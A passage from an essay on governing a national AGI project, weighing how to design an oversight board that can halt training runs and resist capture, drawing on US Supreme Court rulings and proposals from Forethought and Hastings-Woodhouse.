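Some bodies can still be independent of the president. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An inspection board that reported to Congress might qualify, but it couldn't order anyone to stop.

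Congress could also require a judge's approval for the largest training runs, much as it does for some secret surveillance. According to Michigan Public, Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited the courts whose judges serve for life. Judges reviewing training runs would need a clear legal standard and technical advice, and they might refuse a task that looked like making policy.

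The Supreme Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, so a safety officer inside the project might keep some protection, but only until the courts settle the question.

All of these rules could slow the board or stop it from acting, as the Congressional Research Service warns about quorum and supermajority rules in general. The board should therefore be able to order an emergency halt with fewer than six votes.

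### What if the locked board is wrong?

These locks would protect a captured or mistaken board as firmly as a good one. Mistakes are likely because it isn't clear who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Strict qualifications could therefore lock in the wrong profession. A board that wrongly refused approvals could also delay useful discoveries or let a less careful country take the lead.

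Forethought accepts part of this objection. It wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and calls its draft treaty an interim arrangement. Members would agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought also argues for fixed voting shares, because if votes followed population, a country could win control after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. But it concedes that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

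A review date gives anyone trying to pack the board a deadline to aim for. If the rules expire unless members renew them, a faction that would prefer no rules only has to block the renewal. It is safer to keep the existing rules in force until members agree on new ones, because the faction then has to win support for a change. The drawback is that a review may change nothing.

A bigger problem is that Forethought's review would come five years after AGI, when whoever controls the project might be stronger than everyone else combined and have little reason to accept a fair agreement. Reviews every two or three years from the start would take place while the members could still bargain. The draft also lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, so whoever chose that committee could influence when the five years began.

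Emergency amendments would let a board respond to something its founders hadn't foreseen. For example, eight of nine members could change a rule immediately, with the change expiring after 90 days. But a faction trying to pack the board would then have a reason to invent an emergency. If it controlled two selectors, it would have six votes and need only two more, and temporary seats could last long enough for it to approve the one training run it cared about. Emergency amendments should therefore be able to halt work or tighten safeguards, but not change the seats, selectors or voting threshold, so that a faction could misuse them only to obstruct work.

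That limit leaves no quick way to remove captured members. Letting two selectors dismiss the third's appointees would be worse, because a faction that controlled two selectors could then take all nine seats. A court could remove members for proven misconduct, but it would be slow, and a faction trying to pack the board might capture the court first.

It would be better to let many people stop the project and require broad agreement to restart it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, employees and the president could each order a halt, and the board would decide whether work resumed. A captured board could still vote to resume a dangerous run, but it couldn't prevent the interruption. This gives obstructive people more power and would be a poor rule for most public bodies. It seems justified for AGI because a wrong approval may be impossible to undo, whereas a board can usually approve a wrongly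 halted project later. If a rival keeps going, a halt may only change who takes the risk, so a treaty would make this kind of board much more useful.

Two arguments from Forethought favor fixing the board's rules before anyone knows who will run the project. The first is that even powerful leaders have an interest in preventing a seizure of power while nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one. Once someone is in charge, that person may want a weaker board than they would if somebody else ran the project. Forethought also expects that many leaders would seize power only if they found it easy, so imperfect safeguards could still prevent many attempts.
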